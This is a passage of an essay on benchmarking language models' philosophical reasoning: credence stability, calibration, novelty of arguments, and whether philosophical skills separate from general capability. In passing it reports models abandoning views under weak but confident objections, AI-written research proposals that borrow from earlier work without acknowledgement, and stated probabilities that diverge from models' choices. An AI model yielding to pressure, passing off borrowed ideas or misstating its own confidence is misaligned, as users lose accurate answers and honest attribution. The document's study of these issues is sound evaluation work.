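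It's often unclear what counts as a partial retreat. Two people who judged the same 30 responses agreed only 70% of the time about whether the model had retreated at all. A bigger problem is that PPT-Bench doesn't rate how good the arguments are. If Dennett is right, that might be a reason to doubt that anyone's values are as stable as they seem, but not to start harming people. A model that made this distinction could lose marks for conceding that values may be less stable than they seem.

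To separate caving in from updating on a good argument, a tester needs arguments that experts have already rated, such as those in LMCA. The tester would ask for a credence, present either a strong or a weak objection in the same confident tone, and ask again. Here are three invented models that all start with a credence of 0.60 in the view under attack:

| Model | After a strong objection | After a weak objection | Diagnosis |
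|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.58 | Responds to the argument |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | Caves in |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | Ignores the argument |

The tester should use both weak and strong objections, because A and C would look almost equally good with only weak ones, and the test couldn't distinguish A from B with only strong ones. The tester should also use objections the model hasn't considered, because C would be right not to move if its 0.60 already took the strong objection into account.

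Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, instead take a claim that a model believes and suppose, one at a time, other claims that the model doesn't reject. They measure the claim's stability as the share of these suppositions under which its probability stays above the threshold for belief.

The researchers estimated these probabilities from the internal states of 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Claims about city locations were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A model's credence in a claim explained less than half of the variation in stability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, among claims with similar credence, the less stable ones moved more when a user repeatedly challenged them.

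In philosophy, low stability may be a good sign. Suppose a model believes people have a kind of free will that determinism would rule out, but has no settled view about determinism. If we ask it to assume that determinism is true, it should give up its belief in this kind of free will. The measure also covers only claims a model believes, so it doesn't apply to a model that gives each of four theories a credence of 0.25.

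### Coherent, stable and useless

Such a model could do well on most of these tests. Suppose it divides moral theories into utilitarianism, other forms of consequentialism, duty-based theories and virtue ethics, and gives each a credence of 0.25. It then correctly gives consequentialism as a whole 0.5. If it treats every other question the same way and never changes its credences, it will be perfectly coherent and unmoved by bad arguments, even though it has learned nothing from good ones.

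Its credences also depend on an arbitrary choice of categories. If it counted two kinds of duty-based theory separately, each of the five theories would get 0.2, and its credence in consequentialism would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 without any new argument against consequentialism.

Something similar can happen in training. When Dragonevskiy rewarded small models for avoiding Dutch books, half the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration prevented this. But one larger model, with 7 billion parameters, was almost perfectly coherent and almost completely certain about most of the claims. If a model gives every true-or-false claim a credence near 0 or 1, its answers can be coherent even when many of them are wrong.

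### Calibration on questions that have answers

A model can pass a calibration test with uninformative credences. If exactly half the claims in a test are true, a model that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Testers should therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, while one that answers 0.9 or 0.1 and is on the right side 90% of the time scores 0.09.

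The harder problem is finding questions that resemble philosophical ones but have answers. A tester could ask whether a new argument is valid, whether a voting rule satisfies a set of axioms, or whether a proposed definition of an invented concept has a counterexample. All of these require careful reasoning about concepts, and the tester can work out the answers. The questions must be new to avoid contamination.

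A model that is well calibrated on questions with known answers may not be well calibrated on ethics. Developers can train a model not to be overconfident about whether an argument is valid, but they can't do the same for whether utilitarianism is true. Questions with known answers are also likely to be easier. A tester could at least check whether calibration carries over between very different subjects with known answers. If a model is well calibrated on logic but overconfident about voting rules, we have little reason to trust its confidence about utilitarianism.

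### Philosophers' opinions as a yardstick

Another option is to compare a model's credences with what philosophers believe. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions. About 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism. About 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that we have free will and determinism is false, and about 11% thought there is no free will.

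A model that has read the survey could give these three views credences of 0.59, 0.19 and 0.11 by repeating philosophers' opinions, without judging any arguments. The percentages show how many philosophers favor each view, not how confident they are. If 60% of philosophers had a credence of 0.7 in a view and the rest had 0.3, their average credence would be 0.54.

It's also unclear which philosophers a model should match. Most respondents favoured atheism, but most specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured theism. The specialists know the arguments better, but religious people are also more likely to specialise in that field.

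The survey is still some evidence, since philosophers' views partly reflect the arguments they know. A model that gives a credence of 0.99 to a view that few philosophers hold should be able to explain what most philosophers have missed. To find out whether a model does more than repeat the survey, a tester could ask for its own credence and its estimate of how philosophers answered in 2020, then present a strong new argument. The argument should change only the model's own credence.

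### What the credences are for

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord explain how credences in moral theories can guide decisions. When theories measure how good or bad an option is on a common scale, they recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

expected choiceworthiness = the sum over all theories of credence × the option's value on that theory

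Suppose a diner is choosing between pork and a bean stew. On one theory, eating pork is seriously wrong and has a value of −100. On the other, it is harmless and has a value of +10 because he would enjoy it more than the stew. The stew has a value of 0 on both. If he gives the first theory a credence of 0.3, the expected value of pork is 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 10 = −23, so he should choose the stew even though he thinks eating pork is probably fine.

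The stew is the better choice whenever his credence in the first theory is above 1/11, or about 0.09. An error that moves his credence from 0.3 to 0.5 would not change his choice, but one that moves it from 0.12 to 0.05 would. Testers could therefore focus on whether a model's errors change decisions.

Not everyone accepts this approach, partly because it can let a very improbable theory decide almost everything if the stakes are enormous according to that theory. No existing test could show whether a model's credence in such a theory should be 0.001 or 0.00001. It's also hard to compare the size of a wrong on one theory with the size of a benefit on another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose other methods for theories that don't share a scale, including a voting rule for those that only rank the options. Other philosophers think we should follow the theory we find most likely, in which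 case only the order of a model's credences matters.

### When moral truths conflict

All the coherence tests assume that the truths in a subject fit together. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that moral truths may not. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, such as honesty and kindness, which can conflict and have no common measure. Two conflicting beliefs about geography can't both be true, but honesty may really require you to tell a friend a painful truth while kindness requires you not to. You have to decide which value matters more in that situation, and you may justifiably regret sacrificing the other.

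If Queloz is right, some consistency checks would penalise a model for recognising a real dilemma. The checks that avoid this problem depend only on logic and the meanings of words.

| Check | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Credence in utilitarianism can't exceed credence in consequentialism | Yes, because one is a version of the other |
| Credences in "you ought to tell her" and "it is not the case that you ought to tell her" must add up to 1 | Yes, unless a claim and its exact negation can both be true |
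| Credences in "you ought to tell her" and "you ought not to tell her" can't add up to more than 1 | No, because both may be true in a dilemma |
| If neither of two careers is better, a slightly higher salary must make one of them better | No, because they may be too different to be exactly equal |

The law of total probability still holds too, if the possibilities exclude one another and cover every case. "Consequentialism is true" and "consequentialism is false" qualify, but "honesty matters" and "kindness matters" don't, because both can be true.

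The last row matters for ACCoRD, which also checks preference orderings. Queloz discusses Ruth Chang's view that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. Suppose someone thinks this about a career in philosophy and a consulting job. They can prefer a better-paid consulting job to the original one and still not prefer it to philosophy. A test that treated "neither is better" as "equally good" would wrongly mark these preferences as inconsistent.

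Even the remaining checks may be less useful in ethics than in other subjects. In geography, a reasoner can often work out a missing fact from the facts it already has, and a mistake will eventually conflict with them. If moral truths are only loosely connected, as Queloz thinks, a model could hold a false moral belief that never conflicts with its other beliefs.

### Do stated credences guide choices?

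Most of the tests so far assume that a model has the credences it states. But *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) notes that the confidence a model states and the probabilities it assigns to words are different measurements. Language models also may not have credences at all. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models, and propose a new account of credence to make sense of norms about strength of belief.

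*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities models state with the decisions they make. The researchers gave models medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, how likely the patient was to have a condition and what to do. If the stated probability includes everything the model knows that matters for the decision, the decision should reveal nothing more about whether the patient has the condition. As the stated probability rises, the model should also become more likely to choose actions that make sense if the patient has it.

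The models' decisions contained information about patients that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Testers can't use this comparison for utilitarianism, because it requires knowing the truth. But they can check whether choices move in the right direction when credence changes. For example, a tester could ask a model how likely it is that fish feel pain, present a strong argument that they do, and ask again. Other copies of the model would divide a charity's budget between fish welfare and another cause, some after reading the same argument and some without it. If the stated credence rises from 0.4 to 0.7 but the share for fish doesn't change, the credence probably isn't guiding the choice.

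The test works best on choices that a model's training hasn't already decided. A model may give a credence of 0.4 to the claim that a small lie to spare someone's feelings is right, but never tell such a lie because its developers trained it not to. Its choices would then be a poor guide to its credence, even if the credence it reported was accurate.

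## Producing new arguments

Adding to a philosophical debate takes an argument that nobody has made yet, such as a counterexample, a useful distinction or an objection to a premise that everyone accepts. Someone can divide their credence sensibly among the existing views on free will and still have no such argument. A test of this skill has to establish that an argument is new as well as good.

### Kinds of novelty

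In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A student who thinks of a Gettier-style case without having heard of Gettier has done something impressive, though her case adds nothing to the literature. It's hard to tell whether an idea is new even to the language model that produced it, because the model may have been trained on most of the literature.

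It can also be unclear whether an argument is new to the literature. Bertrand Russell described the stopped clock in 1948, fifteen years before Gettier's article, as an example of a true belief that isn't knowledge. But he didn't use it to attack the view that knowledge is justified true belief, so Gettier's argument was new even though a similar case had already been described.

Boden also sorts new ideas by how they come about, and one way is by combining familiar ideas. In 1690 John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He stays willingly, although he couldn't leave. Locke used the case to separate what is voluntary from what is free. Frankfurt's story about Black and Jones combines a similar situation with a question about blame.

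Another way to produce a new argument is to explore what an accepted way of thinking allows. Kane and Widerker had objected that Black needs some sign of what Jones will decide. In 1998 Alfred Mele and David Robb answered with a version that needs no sign, in which a process in a man's brain will make him decide at a certain moment to steal a car, unless he makes that decision on his own at that moment.

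The most radical new ideas change how people think about a problem. In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson asked what we are doing when we hold people responsible, for example by resenting them or feeling grateful to them, and whether we could really stop. This changed what many philosophers thought the debate about free will was about. Such ideas are the closest to what Ruthenis means by philosophical reasoning, but they are also the hardest to test, because it can take decades to find out whether a new question was worth asking.

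### Do models only recombine?

Many people doubt that language models can produce new philosophical arguments. For example, AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* rejects the view that foreseeable language models will independently produce philosophy good and new enough to interest us. A common reason for this doubt is the belief that models only recombine their training data.

"Recombine" can mean two things here. It may mean that every part of a model's argument already occurs somewhere in its training data. That is plausible, but Frankfurt also built his argument from existing parts, an old kind of story and a well-known principle. Or it may mean that a model can only vary arguments that people have already made. That would be a serious limitation, but it doesn't follow from the first claim. Inferring it from the fact that models learn from human texts confuses the two meanings.

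In the radio commentary *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, Laas asks whether models could produce anything that can't be derived from their training data, such as a new school of philosophy. This is a very high standard, because a theorem can be derived from axioms that mathematicians have known for centuries, and proving it is still a discovery. Laas mentions 722 mathematics manuscripts that an AI model wrote and OpenAI published in October 2026, which reportedly solve many open problems. If even a few of the solutions are correct and new, then models can make discoveries in mathematics.

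It could still be true for philosophy, where novelty is harder to establish. When someone solves a famous open problem in mathematics, experts usually know that nobody had solved it before. Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) points out that professional philosophy has no list of open questions that people treat as important.

To test the stronger claim in philosophy, we need a task that a model can't do just by varying familiar arguments. Suppose a utilitarian has already dealt with the trolley problem and infinite well-being, and adds that an experience matters only if the person later remembers it. A model that repeats standard objections will probably raise one of those two problems anyway. A better reply is to ask about a patient who has an operation without painkillers and then takes a drug that erases the memory. The parts of this objection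 are familiar, but the model has to see that they are a problem for this view.

A more ambitious test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1963 and ask it to criticise the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Russell's example of a stopped clock that happens to show the right time could be in the training data, so the test would be whether the model notices that such a case refutes the definition. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the model would have learned from much less text than current models.

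### Scoring novelty and quality separately

A test that combined novelty and quality into one score could give two answers the same mark for opposite reasons. The argument "We should keep our promises because 'promise' has seven letters" may well be new, but it is worthless. A model that repeats Frankfurt's objection has given an excellent argument without producing anything new.

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, measured the quality of essays separately from the rarity of their claims. They used 1,375 essays by people and 1,000 by AI, on two topics. A language model extracted each essay's central claims, and another program turned each claim into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A claim counted as rare if even the most similar claims in the collection were quite different from it. The AI essays scored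 0.998 out of 1 for quality, but their claims scored 0.037 for rarity, compared with 0.170 for claims in the human essays.

This shows that good essays can be unoriginal, but it may exaggerate how unoriginal the AI essays were. If hundreds of essays by the same model count as neighbours, they make one another's claims look common. The measure also compares essays only with others in the collection, so a claim can be rare among these essays but common in published work.

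Rarity and quality had a correlation of −0.67, which Inoshita and colleagues interpret as a trade-off. Some of the correlation could come from mixing the two groups, since nearly all the AI essays had high quality and common claims. Rare claims may also be easier to find if they don't have to be good.

Inoshita and colleagues then multiply originality by quality, so that original but illogical essays don't score well. But they measure originality relative to the average, so unoriginal essays have negative originality scores. Taken literally, the formula gives an essay with an originality of −1 and perfect quality a total of −1, but gives an equally unoriginal essay of half the quality a higher total of −0.5. A tester could avoid this by reporting both scores separately, or by judging originality only for arguments that meet a minimum standard of quality.

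### How to check that an argument is new

The obvious way to check whether an argument is new is to search for earlier versions, but these can be hard to find because they may appear in different words, in another language or in a debate about something else. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described cases much like Gettier's in the eighth century. In one, a thirsty traveller sees a mirage and believes there is water ahead, and there happens to be water at that spot, hidden under a rock. Someone who searched only modern English-language articles would miss this.

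The largest studies of this problem concern research ideas in computer science. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 79 researchers review ideas about language models without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human experts' ideas. But when the AI generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers spent months carrying out ideas of both kinds, after which the AI's ideas no longer scored higher. A good score for a proposal is therefore weak evidence that the finished work will be good.

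In 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research proposals for unacknowledged copying from existing work. The experts found that 24% either paraphrased the method of an earlier paper or borrowed heavily from one without acknowledging it. Automatic plagiarism detectors did poorly at finding these cases. An ordinary reviewer asked to rate novelty may not search this hard, so high novelty ratings may partly reflect what the reviewer hasn't read.

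Philosophical arguments may be even harder to trace to their sources than methods in computer science. A borrowed method usually has several steps that an expert can match with the original one by one, but a philosophical objection may be only one sentence long.

A tester can use an argument published after the model's training data ends, which avoids having to prove that nobody has ever made it before. The tester gives the model an older article, asks for the best objection to it and checks whether the model finds the one that a philosopher later published. A matching objection isn't new to the literature, but the model has probably found it independently. Philosophers often post drafts or give talks long before they publish, however, so the objection may still have been in the training data. The tester also needs to limit how many objections the model can list, because one of fifty might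 match by luck. The model may also find a different objection that is just as good, so experts would have to rate the ones that don't match.

A tester can also write new positions for the model to attack. The model can't have memorised critiques of these positions, but it may have memorised critiques of similar views, so each position should include something, like the utilitarian's rule about memory, that blocks the standard objections. Few of the positions in LMCA, the dataset of rated arguments, were new in this sense. Of the roughly 440 positions in its first edition, Cooper and colleagues wrote only 27 by hand and adapted 168 from books.

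Specialists can also compare arguments by people and models without knowing which is which. They are more likely than other readers to recognise an old argument, but also more likely to recognise a colleague's work. Their guesses about the source may also affect their ratings. One remedy is to have someone rewrite all the arguments in the same plain style.

Replacing the specialists with model judges wouldn't necessarily make the comparison blind. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a preprint in which models had to identify a text's author from the text alone. The best one, Claude Fable 5.2, named the reviewer for 56% of a set of private peer reviews.

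The prediction-market question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* proposed that three judges each rank one AI-generated idea against three ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The judges would have studied philosophy but wouldn't know the encyclopedia's ideas, so they couldn't identify the AI's idea as the only unfamiliar one. But they may also not recognize when the AI has taken its idea from existing work. This design can test whether an idea seems impressive, but someone else has to check whether it is new.

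### Rating models' own critiques with LMCA

LMCA mainly tests how well models judge arguments, but Cooper and colleagues also describe how to use it to test how well models write them. For example, if the dataset has three expert-rated critiques of a position, the tester asks model A to write a fourth. Model B then rates the new critique, using the rating instructions and the three existing critiques with their ratings.

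The examples show model B what the experts considered strong and weak in this debate. Cooper and colleagues consider such ratings fairly accurate and hope to add models' own critiques to their index.

This method measures the quality of a critique but not its novelty. Since LMCA's raters don't mark an objection down for being famous, a model could score well by recalling the best-known objection to each position. To measure novelty too, a tester would have to check whether the new critique repeats one of the three examples and search for it in the literature. Model A may also learn to write critiques that model B overrates, such as those that make confident mistakes, as the weak critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument does. Experts should therefore rate a random sample of the new critiques.

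The first edition contained 478 critiques written by models, about half of the total. The researchers generated a large number of critiques, had the best model judges rate them, and kept many on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly. They made the final selection by hand. Because of this selection, the remark by Cooper and colleagues that the model-written critiques were disproportionately weak doesn't show that models usually write weak critiques.

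This kind of selection can greatly affect the results. Suppose a model writes 100 critiques, 60 of them good. The judges agree about 50 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones, and disagree about the other 10 good and 30 bad ones. If the dataset includes only those 40, 25% of the model's critiques in it will be good, compared with 60% of all the critiques it wrote. A fair comparison would use random samples of critiques by people and models on the same positions. The remark also dates from September 2025, so it doesn't cover the models of 2026.

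### Why passing for a philosopher isn't enough

An early experiment tested whether a model could pass for a particular philosopher. In a 2023 paper, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five. Experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

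This result was impressive for such an old model, but it doesn't show originality. The best way to pass for Dennett is to write what he would have written, so a brilliant objection to his theory of consciousness would probably give the model away. A real philosopher who had changed his mind could also fail the test.

A model can learn style without learning to produce new arguments. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers and three models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. In blind comparisons, expert judges preferred the human imitations 82.7% of the time when the models had only instructions and examples. After the models were trained on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI imitations 62% of the time. Other readers preferred the AI imitations in both cases. Testers who compare philosophical essays should therefore expect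 good style to influence even experts, whether or not an essay contains a new idea.

### AI-written philosophy

For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students once a year from 2023 to 2025 and had them rate anonymous answers by people and an AI system. According to this version of the study, the participants consistently found that the AI lacked originality.

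A version published in 2026 gives a different impression. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, quotes its conclusion that participants credited the AI in blind ratings with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers, but denied in interviews that AI had any philosophical standing. Weinberg suggests that they may have changed their standards to avoid crediting the AI, but also reports the researchers' kinder explanation that the study made them think harder about what philosophy is. The study had only 16 participants and the two accounts of it are hard to reconcile, so it is weak evidence about how original the answers seemed and even weaker evidence about whether they contained anything new.

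In the summer of 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article written mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein explains that he supplied the thesis and worked with Claude like a "heavy-handed supervisor" with a PhD student. He also narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and edited some of the writing. The editors knew how the article had been written before they published it.

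The article shows that a model can write most of a publishable philosophy paper under expert guidance. But Goldstein supplied the thesis and some of the arguments, so publication alone doesn't show that Claude produced a new one. Svensson (2026) notes in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* that Goldstein included a report on the process with the article. If the report is detailed enough, a reader could use it to find out who first proposed each argument, and then search for earlier versions of Claude's.

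The journal has since banned AI-authored content. According to its new policy, quoted in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, journals exist partly to identify talented researchers, and few other institutions can do this. That is a reason to exclude even excellent AI-written articles, so the ban isn't evidence that Claude's arguments were bad or unoriginal.

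Most AI-written papers get much less help from an expert. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, says that journals receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality, though he expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research eventually. A philosopher commenting on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) writes that such papers often contain an interesting idea that he would like to see someone develop properly. But about half of them seem to make the same claim, that AI's limitations prevent it from knowing things or giving testimony.

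This is one person's impression, and the people who prompt the models may be choosing similar topics. But it fits the finding that only about 200 of 4,000 research ideas were distinct. A referee who reads only one of these papers could reasonably find its argument original, missing the repetition that an editor who has received twenty of them would notice. To test originality, evaluators should therefore ask a model for many arguments on the same question and count how many are distinct.

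*AI Philosophy Competition* (Goodsell and Thornley, 2026) announced a contest that should provide better evidence about quality. Entrants could submit up to three essays by the end of October 2026, each written mainly by AI and submitted with a report on how they produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other well-known philosophers, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January.

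The judges know that AI wrote the essays, and their expectations may affect their verdicts. The announcement doesn't mention any human-written essays for comparison. Entrants can also generate hundreds of essays and submit only the best. If a philosopher finds one original essay among 300, the model has produced a new argument, but it took the philosopher's judgement to recognise that the essay was worth submitting.

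## Whether the skills vary independently

If a model writes 300 essays and a philosopher has to pick out the one original essay, the model seems to be better at producing arguments than at recognising good ones, which would mean that its skills vary at least partly independently. Being able to test each skill separately doesn't show this, because a school can set separate exams in addition and subtraction and find that the same pupils come top in both.

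Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so we shouldn't expect the skills to be completely independent. It is more useful to ask whether models with about the same overall capability have different philosophical strengths and weaknesses. If they don't, we would learn nearly as much from one measure of general capability as from nine separate tests.

### Separating a skill from the format of its test

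Two tests can give different results just because one is multiple choice and the other asks for free text. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The tester measures at least two abilities in at least two formats, then calculates the correlation between the scores on each pair of tests.

Suppose we test thirty models on two skills, finding counterexamples and finding unstated premises. Each skill has one multiple-choice test and one free-text test. The table gives invented correlations between the test scores for three possible outcomes.

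| Pair of tests | What they share | If the skills are separate | If format matters most | If there is one general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples in both formats | Skill | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Both skills as multiple choice | Format | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Counterexamples as multiple choice, premises in free text | Neither | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

If the skills are separate, scores on tests of the same skill correlate much more strongly than scores on tests that share only a format. If format matters most, a model that is good at eliminating wrong options does well on both multiple-choice tests, whichever skills they target. If there is only one general ability, all four tests measure it.

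No published study appears to have checked whether models that do well on one philosophical skill also do well on others. The tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig pair two tasks for each concept, such as writing an example and then judging it, but they measure only whether one model's answers agree with each other.

LMCA, the dataset of rated arguments, gives a rough idea of how closely two measures of one skill can agree. Cooper and colleagues scored 28 models on how well they ordered critiques and on how far their ratings were from a person's, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.88. GPT-5 nano, for example, came 22nd at ordering critiques but 11th at matching the person's ratings. Two tests with different critiques would probably agree even less. So a correlation of 0.8 between weighing arguments and some other skill wouldn't by itself show that the two skills are different.

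### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026, is the closest thing to a set of tests of different philosophical skills. It is a weighted average of three benchmarks. LMCA (60%) tests how well models judge critiques, ACCoRD (20%) tests whether their probabilities and preferences are consistent, and DTBench (20%) covers decision theory.

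On each benchmark, 0 corresponds to random guessing. The best achievable score is about 85 on LMCA and about 100 on the other two. The ceiling for the index is therefore:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5's leading score of 73.6 has a margin of error of 2.1 either way, so it was clearly below this ceiling.

An average like this can hide differences between skills. A model with 70 on LMCA, 61 on ACCoRD and 97 on DTBench would score 73.6, and so would a model with 62, 85 and 97. The second model would be much more consistent but noticeably worse at judging arguments. We need each model's separate scores to find out whether the skills vary independently.

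DTBench is about situations like Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so the theory recommends taking one box. In causal decision theory, only the effects of your choice matter. Because the predictor has already filled the boxes, this theory recommends taking both.

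Philosophers agree on what each decision theory recommends in DTBench's cases, even though they disagree about which theory is right. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers, and only these count towards the index. Another 130 ask about models' attitudes, such as whether they would take one box. According to Epoch AI, random guessing gets 40% of the 407 questions right. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 got 98%, which is about 97 on a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100. The best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were still well below their ceilings.

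### Why unequal scores don't prove separate skills

It is tempting to conclude that models have mastered decision theory but not the weighing of arguments. But DTBench may simply be easier. A common model of test scores, the Rasch model, assumes that each test-taker has one ability and each question has a difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here is what it predicts for an easy test with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 4:

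| Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

A model with a single ability of 4 would score 98% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If its ability rose to 6, its hard score would rise by 38 points and its easy score by less than 2. So neither different scores nor different rates of progress prove that the tests measure separate skills.

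DTBench also differs from LMCA in its format and in having answers that people can check. Cooper and colleagues' definition of conceptual questions excludes those with an accessible correct answer. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

It would be better evidence if one model were clearly ahead on LMCA and another clearly ahead on DTBench, because the Rasch model allows such a reversal only through measurement error. But DTBench can hardly separate the best models near its ceiling. Fable 5's result is also hard to use in this comparison, because Cooper and colleagues substituted Opus 5's answers when Fable 5 refused a question.

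### The evidence for a general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman explained this with a single general factor that affects performance on all of them. In 2023 David Ilić found a similar pattern in language models. He analysed the scores of 1,232 models on a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation. Many of those models were modified versions of a few originals, so they weren't independent cases. In the same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

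These studies predate reasoning models, but later work also supports a strong general factor. A late 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found that general capability explained most of the pattern in benchmark scores. It also found a second dimension that set apart Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at long tasks with tools and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

None of these analyses tested the philosophical skills separately, but LMCA's results fit the general pattern. Cooper and colleagues found that a company's newer and larger models were usually better judges of arguments, and that the ranking of models resembled other public rankings. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 and o3 147.1. Their losses at ordering LMCA's critiques were 0.122, 0.115 and 0.094, so the models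 with higher index scores also ordered the critiques better, though three models are far too few for a meaningful correlation.

Even a high correlation between two skills may come entirely from general capability. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.9 with general capability and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Only a higher correlation would suggest that they share something more specific. With twenty models, a measured correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value from about 0.57 to 0.92, so the sample is too small to distinguish two skills that share only general capability from two tests of the same skill.

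### Skills that don't keep up with general capability

A company's strongest model overall is not always its best at philosophy, so general capability doesn't fully explain philosophical skill. Cooper and colleagues say that in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

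When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025, it had the highest score of any reasoning model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But in an older example on LMCA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model without a reasoning mode, gave ratings closer to a person's than Gemini did. The average gap was 0.290 for Claude and 0.319 for Gemini, a larger difference than their margins of error can easily explain.

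Nonsense detection is even more clearly separate from general capability. On BullshitBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro pushed back less often than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, and Qwen 3.5 pushed back much more often than GPT-5.4. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests with unanswerable questions, larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

These results are weaker evidence about ability than about behaviour, because a model can notice nonsense without pushing back. The models' ranking could mostly reflect how each company trains its models to respond to strange requests. If so, general capability might be closely linked to detecting nonsense, even though it isn't closely linked to pushing back.

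The gap may also extend beyond philosophy. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that AI agents had significantly worse judgment than human experts. According to the report, public anecdotes suggest that agents are exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to check. This evidence supports a division between tasks people can check and tasks they can't, but it doesn't show that philosophical skills differ from one another.

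### What reasoning modes do to each skill

Comparing a model with its reasoning mode on and off is another way to look for separate skills. If turning it on improves one skill but not another, the two probably don't depend on exactly the same abilities.

| Skill | Comparison | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting false presuppositions | Six models on loaded requests | Accuracy rose by 2 to 11 points, partly because some models became more sceptical |
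| Noticing confusion: nonsense | 25 pairs of settings | Worse in 11, better in 8, no significant change in 6 |
| Noticing confusion: missing information | Two reasoning models and the ordinary models underlying them | The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average |
| Weighing arguments | Ten pairs of models or settings | Better in 6, worse in 3, unchanged in 1, with only small differences |
| Holding coherent credences | Seven models, with wordings that led to longer or shorter reasoning | Longer reasoning gave no more coherent answers |
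| Correcting errors in mathematics | Reasoning and ordinary models on MATH-500 | Recovery from errors was 40.8%, compared with 17.8% |

Reasoning has improved general capability much more than philosophical skills. Epoch AI says the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. If philosophical skills depended only on general capability, reasoning should have improved them a lot too.

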